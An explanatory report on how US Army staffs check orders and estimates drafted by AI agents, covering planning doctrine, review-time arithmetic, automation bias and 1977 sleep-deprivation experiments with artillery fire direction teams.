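# Human review time as the check on military staff work drafted by AI agents

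## Staff work, AI agents and the limit on review time

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who help a commander understand a situation, decide what to do and tell the units below their part. Most of their output is written: plans, orders, estimates and assessments, known as staff work or staff products. US military personnel now use AI agents for some of this drafting, and the agents can produce a first version in minutes. As a safeguard, a person reads the draft before anyone acts on it, but faster drafting does not give a headquarters more hours for this reading.

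### What a staff makes, and who signs it

No commander can follow everything that bears on a decision, so armies divide the work among staff sections. A brigade or division headquarters has separate sections for intelligence, operations, logistics, personnel, communications and other fields. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists duties common to every section, including advising the commander, preparing plans and orders, and keeping a running estimate, which is a continuously updated assessment of the situation in the section's field. An essay about the size of headquarters, published in the online defense journal War on the Rocks, treats the running estimate as the basic unit of staff work because that is where a section turns raw information into something a commander can use.

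The best-known product of staff work is the operation order, which tells subordinate units what to do, when, where and why. It consists of a base order and annexes, where the staff sections put their technical detail. Warning orders go out before it so subordinate units can start preparing, and fragmentary orders amend it once the operation is under way.

Each staff section drafts its own part of an order. The operations officer usually appoints one planner to compile the parts, and the chief of staff (at a division or higher) or the executive officer (at a brigade or battalion) supervises the work. The staff then checks the whole order for gaps and contradictions. Finally, the commander signs the base order but normally not the attachments, though the Army wants commanders to look through those before signing. A commander can delegate approval, but the Army still holds the commander alone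 responsible for what the command does or fails to do. In practice, the commander relies largely on other people's checking when signing a long order.

### Seven steps in a third of the time

The Army uses the seven-step military decision-making process to turn a mission into an order. At receipt of mission, the headquarters alerts its planners, gathers maps and the higher headquarters' order, and works out how much time it has. In mission analysis, the staff works out what that order requires, what it knows and what it has to assume. In the third step, the staff develops courses of action (COAs), which are possible ways to accomplish the mission, in enough detail to compare them. In the fourth step, COA analysis, the staff war-games each COA against the enemy's likely moves, and in the fifth it compares them on criteria that the commander has approved. The commander then picks one, changes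 one or sends the staff back to start again. In the seventh step, the staff writes up the choice as an operation order, issues it and hands it to the people who will run the operation.

The process in the 2020 guide is still in use. The Army has since added a field manual devoted to planning, which it announced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. Three brigade staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point about a recent training rotation, describe the same seven steps.

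They also give the same rule for dividing time. A headquarters may use up to one third of the time between receiving its mission and starting the operation, and the rest goes to its subordinate units so they can plan, rehearse and move. If a brigade receives a mission 24 hours before it must begin, its headquarters gets eight hours. By the rule of thumb in the U.S. Army guide, producing the order takes 15 to 20 percent of the planning time, or 72 to 96 minutes. Some planners first set aside a quarter of the total for surprises, which leaves the headquarters six hours, including 54 to 72 minutes to produce the order. The Army advises staffs to work on the order throughout, so some checking can start early, but the complete text exists only near the end, when the same people are still writing it.

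A division at war does staff work without a break. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (LSCO means large-scale combat operations), describes a headquarters that controls the current fight, prepares the next one and plans the one after that, all at the same time, while issuing fragmentary orders daily. The cell that plans furthest ahead has nine authorized posts and needs about two days for a full planning cycle, and the cell that prepares the next fight has five posts. Harrell reports that divisions struggle to fill both cells.

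### What an agent does, and how many there are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task with tools and data. Given an instruction, it can open files, pull figures out of them, fill in a template and save the result as a draft, while a chatbot answers a question. The officer who has to check an agent's estimate may not have opened any of the sources behind it, whereas an officer who pastes documents into a chatbot has at least handled them.

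Most published figures for the US military concern GenAI.mil, the portal through which the Department of War (as the Defense Department now calls itself) offers commercial AI models to its personnel. In spring 2026 the portal added a Google tool for building agents without writing code. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* gave automatic after-action reports as an example of its use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) cites an unnamed official's count of over 103,000 agents by mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, and about 180,000 sessions a week. Some of the most popular agents drafted after-action reports and staff estimates, which users are supposed to review before submitting.

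The Department of War (2026) later reported that over 1.6 million people had used the portal, with hundreds of thousands of agents in its first six months. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department added models from two more companies on August 31. By then, more than 1.7 million people had used the portal, out of more than 3 million personnel, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. A separate system, the Agent Network, has scanned intelligence and operational data since June to draft options for commanders.

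These figures count users and sessions, so they don't show how many estimates or orders began as an agent's draft. They also exclude classified networks, because the portal is accredited only up to controlled unclassified information. The claims about speed come from people who build the tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent had cut one cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, and that another had cut the time for a spot report, a short account of an event on the ground, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports both figures. At that speed, one person could produce 40 spot reports an hour instead of three. Units may not request that many, but writing time would no longer prevent it.

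### Checking a claim and judging a plan

A claim is a single statement in a staff product that someone can check by itself, such as a grid reference, a time or a unit's task. An example in the U.S. Army guide shows where claims end. A brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand, so it can maneuver for only another 24 hours. The staff should therefore request 400,000 gallons more and draw a limit of advance on the map in case the fuel comes late.

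The first statement is a claim that a reviewer can check against the supply record. The second is also a claim, but checking it means redoing the calculation with the brigade's rate of consumption. The third is a recommendation. Whether the brigade should stop at that line depends on the enemy, how much people trust the resupply, and how much risk the commander will take, and a reviewer can't settle those questions from records.

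A plan can be bad even if every fact in it is accurate. The Army warns of this in its advice on comparing courses of action. One technique scores each course of action on every criterion and adds up the scores, which can make "one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty" even if all the data are correct. A sound plan can also contain a factual error, such as a wrong grid reference that sends a company to the wrong hill. The two kinds of error need different reviewers, because a lieutenant with access to the right database can check a grid reference, but finding the flaw in a scheme of maneuver takes someone with experience planning them.

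Review depth is how thoroughly a reviewer checks a draft, from skimming it, to comparing it with sources, to reworking its reasoning. A reviewer who skims the fuel paragraph notices that 200,000 gallons sounds about right. One who compares it with the source checks that number against the supply record. One who reworks the reasoning recalculates the 24-hour figure and may ask whether the consumption rate was for road marches or for fighting across country.

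Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. Reviewing a draft claim by claim can miss omissions, because an annex that fails to mention a minefield contains no claim about the minefield to check. A former staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House, writing in War on the Rocks, lists surrender to automation bias under high stress among the main dangers of automating staff work. The essay on headquarters size says that an officer who reviews a polished recommendation at machine speed faces a different mental task from one who built it. Both writers argue from experience and other people's research, and neither quantifies the effect.

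### The arithmetic of review

Review bandwidth is the amount of checking that the available reviewers can do in the time available. Set against the amount of material, it gives a simple fraction:

share of claims checked = (reviewers × minutes each) / (claims × minutes per claim)

In an illustrative case, an order contains 400 claims, and a reviewer needs two minutes to compare each one with its source. Checking them all takes 800 minutes. Six reviewers with an hour each have 360 minutes in total, enough to check 45 percent of the claims. If three such orders arrive in the same hour, the work grows to 2,400 minutes and the reviewers can check only 15 percent.

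| Illustrative case | Minutes available | Minutes needed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, six reviewers, an hour each | 360 | 800 | 45% |
| One order, half an hour each | 180 | 800 | 22.5% |
| Three orders, an hour each | 360 | 2,400 | 15% |
| Three orders, half an hour each | 180 | 2,400 | 7.5% |

When an operation speeds up, each reviewer has fewer minutes, which reduces the numerator of the fraction. More drafts mean more claims, which increases the denominator. The two effects multiply, so halving review time and tripling the number of drafts leaves one sixth of the original coverage.

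More reviewers would help, but checking the single order in full within the hour would take 14 people. The two planning cells that Harrell describes have 14 authorized posts in total, so if they did all the checking, nobody would be left to plan. Checking three orders would take 40 people.

The number of errors that get through matters more than the percentage of claims checked. Suppose one claim in a hundred is wrong and, generously, that reviewers catch every error in the claims they check. The six reviewers check 180 claims in their hour whether they have one order or three, so on average they catch 1.8 errors either way. That leaves 2.2 errors to go out to the units with one order and 10.2 with three, nearly five times as many.

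The figure of two minutes per claim depends on review depth. A reviewer who skims at ten seconds a claim gets through a 400-claim order in about 67 minutes, and six reviewers could skim all three orders within the hour without opening a source. If reworking the reasoning takes ten minutes a claim, the same six people cover 9 percent of one order in that hour. Reporting that officers reviewed an order therefore means little without the depth of the review. The fraction of claims reviewed also counts all claims equally, though a wrong phase line can do far more harm than a wrong paragraph number.

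The limit on review time also affects a staff that writes its own orders, but less severely, because the same people write and check. When they are short of time, they write less. The Army allows a commander in a great hurry to direct the staff to develop one course of action instead of several. Because the volume of work falls along with the time to review it, the fraction that gets checked holds up better than it otherwise would. When an agent does the drafting, the volume can grow while the review time shrinks.

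A fair reply is that the agent also frees the hours the staff used to spend writing. Brigade officers writing for the Modern War Institute make this their main argument for the tools. If an agent saves a staff 30 hours of drafting on an order, and a full check of the order takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, the staff still saves 16 hours and 40 minutes. But the headquarters has to spend some of the saved hours on checking, when it could as easily issue the order sooner, ask for two more products or manage with fewer officers.

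## The checks in Army orders doctrine and the human drafter they assume

The Army's planning process includes checks for mistakes in orders. Some come before anyone writes the order, some apply to the written text, and some come after the order goes out, when the leaders who must carry it out explain it back to the commander. The Army designed these checks for staffs that write their own orders. Some of the checks depend on the drafter being a person, while others work regardless of who or what wrote the order.

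Most of this doctrine is in two field manuals, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), or FM 5-0, and the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2022), or FM 6-0. FM 5-0 replaced six chapters and four appendices of the 2014 edition of FM 6-0. Joint headquarters, which combine several services, plan under a separate publication, JP 5-0. The descriptions below of the checks through the confirmation brief follow the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a staff reference guide that came out 17 months before the new FM 5-0.

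Human staffs don't always follow the process well. The U.S. Army issued its handbook *Military Decision-Making Process* to reverse bad planning trends that observers had seen at its training centers and in exercises.

### Before anyone writes the order

The earliest check is the running estimate. Each staff section compares its estimate of its own field with incoming reports and corrects it when they differ. The estimates later become the starting point for the order's annexes, so if the logistics section has kept its estimate up to date, the supply annex starts from the right amount of fuel. The check catches stale figures and plans that rely on resources the unit no longer has.

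It can't catch reports that were false to begin with. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives the example of enemy body counts in the Vietnam War. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, so a staff could have kept its figures up to date and still been wrong. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was a good measure of success.

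The next check is a war game of each course of action against the enemy. Each turn consists of an action, a reaction and a counteraction, and for a brigade it usually covers six to eight hours of the operation. The staff member who represents a unit states its task and purpose, its movement during the turn, and the orders and reports it will send. The staff can record the results in a synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit does in each period. A war game can show that a battalion will arrive too late, or that two attacks need the same artillery at the same time.

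War games are slow. The U.S. Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. At that rate, a brigade needs two to three hours to war-game one course of action for a 24-hour operation, which takes three or four turns. Three courses of action would take six to nine hours, and a headquarters with a day's notice has eight hours for all its planning. In its simplest form, a war game is a few key leaders talking the operation through. Some headquarters skip the war game. Harrell reports that in exercises, division planners typically go straight from course of action development to targeting.

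Planners use their own knowledge and experience to fill in the parts of the order that the war game didn't cover, so they know which parts are guesses.

### Checking the written order

Once the staff has a full draft, it reconciles the order by checking that its parts agree. It compares the mission statement, the commander's intent and the list of information the commander needs with the concept of operations and the supporting plans, such as the artillery plan. It also checks every attachment against the base order. These checks catch gaps and contradictions, such as an artillery annex that supports an attack the base order no longer includes.

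The Army describes two ways to check an order. In one, a senior member of the staff, such as the operations officer or the executive officer, reads the order and tells the staff how to fix any problems. In the other, the staff meets, and the people responsible for each field (intelligence, fires, sustainment and so on) brief their part of the order to that leader, who listens for inconsistencies.

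In a crosswalk, the staff compares its order with those of the higher commander and adjacent units and looks for mismatches. Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk* also includes the orders of subordinate commanders. A crosswalk can catch a task that the higher headquarters assigned and the draft left out, a boundary that two neighboring units have drawn in different places, or an attack timed for an hour when an adjacent unit expects to be crossing the same road. A mismatch doesn't show which order is wrong. The staff may need to change its draft or have the adjacent unit change its plan, so someone has to know why each order reads as it does.

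Then the order goes to the commander for approval. The commander chose the course of action and told the staff how much risk to accept, and can compare the text with that decision from memory. This comparison is a good way to spot an order that has drifted from the commander's intent, but it's a much weaker check on the annexes, which the commander normally doesn't sign.

### After the order goes out

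The Army prefers the commander and staff to brief the order to subordinate commanders in person and hand over a written copy. It advises against pasting the text into slides and wants the briefing to focus on maps, graphics and how units interact.

Immediately afterwards, subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief. They tell the higher commander how they understand the intent, the mission and the concept of operations, what their unit has to do and why, and how their mission relates to those of the other units. The commander compares their account with what the order was meant to convey. This check is good at finding misunderstandings, but if the order itself is wrong, a subordinate who has understood it perfectly will repeat the mistake, and someone else in the room has to notice it.

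A backbrief comes later, after subordinate leaders have done some of their own planning. They explain to the commander how they intend to carry out the mission, so the commander can compare their plans with the intent and with each other. This can reveal that a task isn't feasible in the time allowed, or that two battalions plan to use the same bridge.

In a rehearsal, leaders go through the operation in sequence, often by walking across a large model of the terrain while each says what their unit is doing. This checks the plan against time, distance and the other units' movements at once. Of all the checks, a rehearsal is the most likely to find an error of position or sequence that looks harmless on paper.

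Inside the headquarters, the planners also hand the order over to the people who will run the operation. Harrell reports that this usually means only dropping digital files in a folder, and recommends a face-to-face briefing over a map, which can take 15 minutes. The receiving team asks questions and finds refinements that the planners missed after "days of admiring the same problem."

### A reversed phase line

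A phase line is a control measure, a line on the map that coordinates units by marking how far they have advanced. Suppose a brigade is attacking east and its division has drawn two phase lines across the route, Amber at 5 kilometers from the start and Cobalt at 12. The commander approved a plan in which 1st Battalion advances to Amber and stops, and artillery fires on the ground beyond it. 2nd Battalion then passes through 1st Battalion and goes on to Cobalt.

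The draft order swaps the two names, telling 1st Battalion to stop at Cobalt and 2nd Battalion to pass through and go on to Amber. If the mistake is only in the paragraph that gives battalions their tasks, the artillery annex still has the guns firing beyond Amber, onto ground that 1st Battalion will be crossing. If the mistake runs through the whole text, the annex has the guns firing beyond Cobalt and the order is internally consistent, but the neighboring brigade and the division's artillery still expect the brigade to stop at Amber.

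| Check | Names reversed in one paragraph | Names reversed throughout the text |
|---|---|---|
| Running estimates | Little help, though the logistics section may see that the distance doesn't match its fuel estimate | The same |
| War game | Takes place before the error, but its matrix records the right sequence | The same |
| Reconciliation | Probably catches it, because the tasks contradict the artillery annex | Probably misses it, unless the reader compares the text with the map |
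| Crosswalk | Catches it if the reviewer compares each phase line with the division's order | The same |
| Commander's approval | May catch it, if the commander remembers which line came first | The same |
| Confirmation brief | May catch it, if the artillery commander hears 1st Battalion name Cobalt | Depends on the commander, because the subordinates agree with each other |
| Backbrief | Probably catches it, because 1st Battalion now plans a 12-kilometer advance | The same |
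| Rehearsal | Almost certainly catches it, because 2nd Battalion would have to walk backwards | The same |

The crosswalk result depends on the division having drawn the lines. If the brigade had drawn them, the division's order wouldn't mention them, and a reviewer would have to look for the error in the battalions' orders, which would probably have copied it.

The later checks are the most reliable here, but they leave the least time to fix an error. If the reversal is discovered at a rehearsal 20 hours into a 24-hour timeline, the battalions have four hours to change plans they built on the wrong lines.

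In the Army guide's example of a decision table, the commander commits the reserve if the enemy breaks through phase line Black while 1st Battalion is down to 60 percent of its combat power. If an order got either name wrong, the commander could commit the reserve too early or too late.

### What the checks take for granted

The Army guide doesn't state what these checks assume about the drafter, so readers have to infer it from the procedures. Most of these assumptions are so ordinary that nobody had a reason to write them down.

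One assumption is that the drafter has read the higher headquarters' order. Early in course of action development, planners copy the division's phase lines, boundaries and objectives onto their own sketch. A planner who has done that may notice the reversed names while typing and fix them without telling anyone. An AI agent works from whatever text it receives, which could be the division's full order, an extract, or another agent's summary.

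No matter who wrote the draft, the crosswalk still works in this case as long as the reviewer opens the division's order and compares the draft with it. Checking the draft against an AI-generated list of the division's tasks is much weaker, since the draft may have come from the same list and would then repeat any errors in it.

The doctrine also assumes that someone can question the drafter. When an officer who wrote the artillery annex briefs it during reconciliation, the leader can ask why the guns fire beyond Amber, and the officer can explain. If an agent wrote the annex, the officer can explain its contents but may not know the reasons behind them. The officer could ask the agent, but its answer would be new text that might not describe how it produced the draft.

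How much this matters depends on where the ideas came from. The officers in the Modern War Institute article had an AI tool draft their orders from a transcript of the plans officer talking through the scheme of maneuver, so the plans officer could still answer questions about it. It would be different if the agent had also devised the scheme. Their executive officer also prompted an AI tool for difficult questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting. This questioning doesn't depend on who typed the order, as long as the people in the meeting understand the plan.

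The process also assumes that an order takes time to write. Staffs normally issue three warning orders first, and each gives supervisors and subordinate units a partial version to react to. Someone who sees the phase lines in the third warning order can correct them before the final order exists. An agent can produce the whole order at once, so the supervisor receives a finished document without having learned from earlier versions. A staff can keep this check by still issuing and reading the warning orders, though that uses some of the time the agent saved.

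Reviewers also tend to treat careless writing as a sign of careless thinking. A busy executive officer looks harder at a paragraph with last week's date in it or a half-finished sentence. Suppose, as an invented example, that an order has 60 paragraphs and six contain a factual error. Four of those six look sloppy, and so do nine of the 54 correct ones. An executive officer who checks only the 13 sloppy paragraphs finds four of the six errors. If an agent writes all 60 in the same clean style, with the same six errors, checking 13 at random finds 1.3 errors on average.

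The brigade officers encountered the same problem. Their tools produced polished text containing errors, such as inverted phase lines, without flagging them. The officers call this "hidden confidence" and consider it the most dangerous failure they saw. They credit their section chiefs with catching the errors, because the chiefs refused to treat the AI's output as already checked.

Reconciliation depends on an order having several authors. The operations officer and the artillery officer each write their own part, so a mistake by one will usually contradict what the other wrote. If each misnames a phase line once in 100 orders, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will make the same mistake in at most one order in 10,000. When a single agent writes both parts (the right-hand column of the table), one misreading can end up in both, and the order will be consistent but wrong.

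An agent can also make reconciliation easier. Staffs spend a lot of effort keeping their timelines, task lists and matrices consistent after every change, and the brigade officers found that AI took over much of that work. Fewer contradictions help the units that receive the order, but a reviewer who finds none has learned less about whether the order is correct than if five people had written its parts separately.

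Of these checks, the rehearsal works best when an agent has drafted the order, because 2nd Battalion's commander will find the error when the route leads backwards across the terrain model, whoever wrote it. The backbrief works nearly as well, provided the battalion commanders have planned the mission themselves. If a battalion has an agent turn the brigade's order into briefing notes, its commander can give a fluent confirmation brief or backbrief that only repeats the order to the brigade commander, without having noticed any errors in it.

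Units rehearse major operations, but a division at war issues fragmentary orders every day and can't rehearse them all in full. Nobody rehearses a running estimate or an assessment. For those products, the main check on an agent's draft is a person reading it and comparing it with its sources.

### Rules for AI drafts

Some officers have begun to propose new rules. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, warns planners against relying too heavily on AI outputs and numerical measures of success. He calls for changes to doctrine, organization, training and leadership so that AI remains a tool and people still make the judgments. His article focuses more on planning as a whole than on reviewing individual documents.

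The brigade officers writing for the Modern War Institute are more specific, though their views are their own and not official policy. They want brigades to ban AI from writing the commander's intent, choosing the decisive operation (the part of the plan that directly accomplishes the mission) or producing anything that needs a commander's approval, unless a person explicitly validates the result. Each unit would write these limits into its standing procedures before an operation puts them under pressure. The officers also cite the Defense Department's framework for responsible AI, which requires AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, with people accountable for their use.

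They argue that a brigade needs three things before it adopts the tools: one authoritative version of its information, a system for tracking versions of documents, and a named validator for each class of product. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. They expect that FM 5-0 will eventually need a chapter on AI-enabled staff work, and they urge the Army not to wait a decade to write it. They also think staff colleges should teach officers how to check AI output as part of the core curriculum.

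Naming a validator would partly restore what is lost when an AI drafts the artillery annex, because the executive officer would again have one person to ask about it. To answer for the phase lines, the validator would have to compare the annex with the division's order, not just read it through and sign it. Being named wouldn't give the validator any more time to do this.

If every part of the order takes its phase lines from a single list, a reviewer can check that list against the division's order once, instead of checking every sentence that mentions Amber or Cobalt. But any error in the list will appear in every annex, and reconciliation won't find it because the annexes all agree. A brigade that works this way should therefore check the list before anyone, human or AI, starts drafting from it.

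## Sleep loss and error checking: the artillery fire direction experiments

The review-time calculation was based on an alert reviewer who needs two minutes to check a claim, but a headquarters at war works around the clock, and the officer who checks an order at four in the morning may have been awake since the day before. In 1977, US Army researchers had artillerymen do their normal jobs without sleep until the scenario ended or they quit. The men worked on targets and firing data, not staff products, but some of their duties resembled checking a draft because they could skip them without anyone complaining at the time.

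### A fire direction center in a tent

Artillery crews usually can't see their targets. An observer farther forward radios in the target's location, and a small team near the guns, called the fire direction center, works out the direction, elevation and propellant charge the crews need. The teams in the experiment did this by hand, with charts, slide rules and graphs.

The US Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine ran the study in Natick, Massachusetts, with two other military laboratories. The fullest account is *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat* (Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, 1981). The researchers recruited four five-man teams, all volunteers aged 18 to 24 from two battalions of the 82nd Airborne Division, and put each team in a tent inside a climate-controlled chamber. A team had an officer in charge, a sergeant who computed the firing data, two chart operators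 who each plotted the targets, and a radio operator. Role players radioed in scripted requests and played the gun crews on the telephone. The script made equivalent demands every six hours, so the researchers could compare a team's work at hour 40 with its work at hour 4. The teams spent about 48 minutes of each six hours on a simulated move to a new position, when the men ate, filled in questionnaires and gave urine samples.

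The researchers told Teams 1 and 4 to expect a single challenge that could run for 86 hours. The researchers thought no one could manage that long without sleep, and they wanted to see how the teams broke down. Teams 2 and 3 had two 38-hour challenges with 34 hours of rest between them. All four teams trained for three days first, and none could set up shifts or leave to sleep.

Both 86-hour teams quit. Team 1 stopped at 7 a.m. after 48 hours, when a very drowsy chart operator decided to leave and the officer withdrew the whole team. Team 4 stopped at 4 a.m. after 45 hours, at the sergeant's prompting. Both teams had made errors that would have endangered friendly troops. Teams 2 and 3 finished both their challenges, although Team 3 did most of the second with four men because a chart operator dropped out after six hours.

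Banderet and colleagues didn't take 48 hours as a hard limit. Both teams stopped near the low point of the body's daily cycle, and in real combat they could have gone on for some time, perhaps getting steadily worse. The researchers concluded that a well-trained team can work effectively for 38 hours without sleep if it starts rested and its surroundings are comfortable.

### Duties that held up and duties that lapsed

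Some requests needed an answer at once. In an unplanned mission, an observer called for fire on a new target and often followed up with several small adjustments. If the team's data were late or wrong, the role players told them. All four teams stayed accurate on these missions until they stopped, but three of them slowed down. *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, which Banderet, Stokes and colleagues published a year earlier, reports that an adjustment took about 30 seconds at the start and more than 35 percent longer later on. Video recordings showed that the men sometimes worked more slowly to stay accurate, taking longer over their own tasks and relying more on the team's double checks.

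Other duties were preparation, which the team had to fit in when it could:

- Preplanning: the team received coded messages about targets that the guns might have to hit later, computed the firing data in advance and sent it to the guns.
- Prioritizing: the team told the guns which two of 16 preplanned targets mattered most.
- Revising: after each move, the team recomputed the data for 12 targets from a written list.
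- Updating: about two and a half hours into each block, the sergeant applied new weather corrections to 12 targets.

The role players gave no feedback on this work, but they called for fire on 50 to 70 percent of the preplanned targets, usually at least 15 minutes after sending them. This table shows how much of the preparation the teams never did in their first 36 hours, according to the 1981 report.

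| Team | Planned length | Preplanning | Revising | Updating | All target preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 hours | 4% | 4% | 100% | 21% |
| 4 | 86 hours | 9% | 28% | 86% | 30% |
| 2 | 38 hours, twice | 2% | 0% | 12% | 4% |
| 3 | 38 hours, twice | 9% | 0% | 36% | 12% |

Fatigue can't explain all of these gaps. Team 1 rarely did its updating, even when fresh, and Team 4 gave it up after a token start. The sergeants may have been sensible to skip it, because a missed update put the data off by only 3 to 10 mils. A mil is 1/6,400 of a circle, so a sideways error of 10 mils moves a shell about 50 meters at a range of five kilometers.

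Other duties got worse over time. By 48 hours, Team 4 had failed to do 19 percent of its preplanning, 34 percent of its prioritizing and 49 percent of its revising, though the researchers had to extrapolate the last three hours. In 87 percent of the cases in which Team 1's sergeant failed to name a priority target, the firing data were already at the guns and he only had to announce a number. The researchers suspected that men struggling to keep up with their preplanning either didn't hear the message or forgot it.

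A radio call for fire on a preplanned target got the men's attention, but they responded slowly when they hadn't prepared the data in advance. With the data ready, a team answered in 8 to 10 seconds. After 42 hours, Team 1 took more than five times as long. When several requests came together after about 45 hours, its median response time was over 300 seconds, while the doctrinal standard was under 20. Teams also deliberately left out correction factors to save time.

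Team 4's radio operator provides the cleanest comparison, because one man used the same skill on two duties. He decoded the coordinates of preplanned targets almost every time, even late in the run, and the chart operators couldn't start without them. He also had to decode reports of where friendly units were, which nobody else needed right away. The share of these reports he left undone rose from about 30 percent to about 80 percent.

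Banderet and colleagues gave three reasons why performance on the unplanned missions held up. The men knew the work thoroughly. An outside signal roused them to start it, and it took only a short burst of effort. They also heard quickly if they had done it badly. Updating had none of this outside support, because one man did it alone and nobody asked about it or commented on it.

The experiment didn't vary these features one at a time, so it can't show which mattered most. Teams 1 and 4 were also weaker at the start, and the prospect of 86 hours may have worn them down early. With two teams in each design, nobody can separate these influences.

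Each six-hour block had two lulls of 10 to 12 minutes with no new tasks. Team 2 rested and chatted during the lulls, while Teams 1 and 4 came to spend much of that time on formal task talk. In Teams 1 and 4, the proportion of task talk rose before the backlog started to grow, which was an early hint of trouble. The proportion fell again after 24 to 30 hours, although the backlog was still growing.

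### Reviewing a draft as work nobody asks for

None of the teams reviewed a document, so applying these results to staff work is an inference. But review shares several features with the duties that lapsed. A draft annex arrives in a section's inbox much as a coded target message arrived in the tent, and the reviewer, who often works alone, decides when to deal with it and how thoroughly. A skimmed annex looks the same as a properly checked one when it leaves the section. An error the reviewer misses may not be found until a rehearsal many hours later, if it is found at all.

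Suppose an operations officer at 4 a.m. has to check phase lines Amber and Cobalt against the division's order, and a battalion calls to ask where its fuel is. The officer will answer the call and put off the check, which may never happen if the staff's own order has to go out at six. When an agent drafts that order, even opening the division's order is a separate step that a tired officer has to decide to take.

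Belenky, Krueger and colleagues reviewed the wider research for the Army in *Effects of Continuous Operations (CONOPS) on Soldier and Unit Performance* (1987). They found that sleep loss does the most harm to long, difficult and complex tasks and to tasks that depend on short-term memory, while practice and immediate feedback offer some protection. Checking an annex against its sources takes a long time, gives almost no immediate feedback, and requires the reviewer to remember a figure while looking for it in another document.

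Some checking survived in the tent, however. Two chart operators plotted each target, and their charts had to agree before the team could move on toward firing, so nobody had to remember to do the check. It took more time as the men tired. One of Team 4's chart operators plotted 8 percent of targets inaccurately at first and 36 percent later. Each time the charts disagreed, the officer and both operators had to resolve the difference while the sergeant waited.

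A headquarters could build review into its work in the same way. For example, it could refuse to issue an order until one officer has read the phase lines aloud from the division's order while another follows in the draft. Confirmation briefs and backbriefs already force some review, because a commander is waiting for an answer. Running estimates and daily fragmentary orders usually don't. The double check in the tent relied on two men plotting separately, so two annexes written by the same agent wouldn't replace it.

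The experiment's closest measure of missed errors was its count of large mistakes in the data sent to the guns. Errors of 30 mils or more became more common in Team 1 between 24 and 48 hours, but not in the other three teams. Large mistakes across the four teams included reversed digits, miscopied coordinates and data for the wrong target. Banderet and colleagues expected the officer and the sergeant, in particular, to notice errors of this size, so they thought that missing them might reflect a lapse in memory, perception or reasoning.

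### Did tired teams fire on a hospital?

*The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, a 1994 book chapter by Belenky, Penetar and colleagues, gives a more alarming account of the experiment. In this account, the investigators sometimes called for fire on a target such as a hospital. Early in the simulation, a team would check its map, see what the target was and question the request. After about 24 hours, the teams had stopped updating their maps and would fire without hesitation.

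The chapter cites the 1981 report for this episode, but neither of Banderet's reports contains it. The nearest passage suggests the opposite, because Team 4's officer was still concerned about clearing targets in restricted areas until he agreed that his men had had enough. The reports do support part of the story. The radio operator neglected position reports, which would have left the map out of date, and two teams made errors that endangered friendly troops.

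The hospital calls may still have happened. Researchers from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research took part in the study, and Banderet and colleagues left the Walter Reed data out of both reports. Gregory Belenky worked at Walter Reed, so he may have heard about the calls from colleagues, but without a published record the story is only an anecdote.

Other details changed in the retelling. The 1987 review states that every team had withdrawn by 48 hours, but two of the four completed everything the researchers asked of them.

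In the 1994 version, tired people stop questioning what they receive. Banderet's reports support a narrower claim, that tired people stop doing the groundwork that would give them a reason to question it. The difference matters for review because a brigade could address the narrower problem by having someone else keep the map or the list of phase lines current.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Belenky also interviewed crews involved in friendly-fire incidents. In one, a platoon of six Bradley fighting vehicles had had only short, broken sleep in more than 48 hours of operations when an Iraqi column drove into its line at night. Crews on the right of the line destroyed two of their own platoon's vehicles on the left, and all the men inside escaped unhurt. The crews could still aim and fire accurately, but they had lost track of which way was forward. Nobody had measured their sleep, and a night battle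 at close range is confusing for rested crews too.

### How much sleep a headquarters gets

Few people in a headquarters go 48 hours without sleep, but many sleep too little for days on end. At the National Training Center in California, Walter Reed researchers studied sleep in battalion-sized task forces during 14-day exercises. Belenky and colleagues reported that soldiers in squads and vehicle crews averaged 7 to 8 hours a night. People at battalion and brigade level, where staffs write and check orders, averaged little more than 4. The junior soldiers improved over the two weeks, but toward the end the senior ones were "droning," a Ranger School term for carrying on without grasping the situation or taking the initiative.

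Short naps may not make up the difference. Some commanders told the researchers that they had taken a four-hour nap and felt no better. They typically said they had slept in a corner of the operations center, where there is radio noise and talking all night. Belenky and colleagues suspected that the noise kept breaking up the commanders' sleep without fully waking them. They drew on an experiment by the sleep researcher M. H. Bonnet, who played tones to sleeping volunteers every two or three minutes. The volunteers slept for nearly the normal time but got no benefit from it the next day, even when the tones changed only their brain waves.

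Cutting sleep to get more work done also helps only briefly. In a computer model of an artillery unit, crews who slept four hours a night at first put more accurate fire on target than crews who slept seven, because they had three more hours a day to work. After two or three days they fell behind, and their output kept dropping. The model is based on laboratory data, and firing guns is different from reading orders, but a headquarters that cut sleep to make time for review might have the same problem within the first week of an operation.

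A later survey suggests that officers in real deployments slept about as little. Miller, Shattuck and Matsangas (2011), in *Sleep and Fatigue Issues in Continuous Operations*, questioned 49 Army officers taking a course at Fort Benning and analyzed the answers of 46 who had returned from combat deployments. Most were captains.

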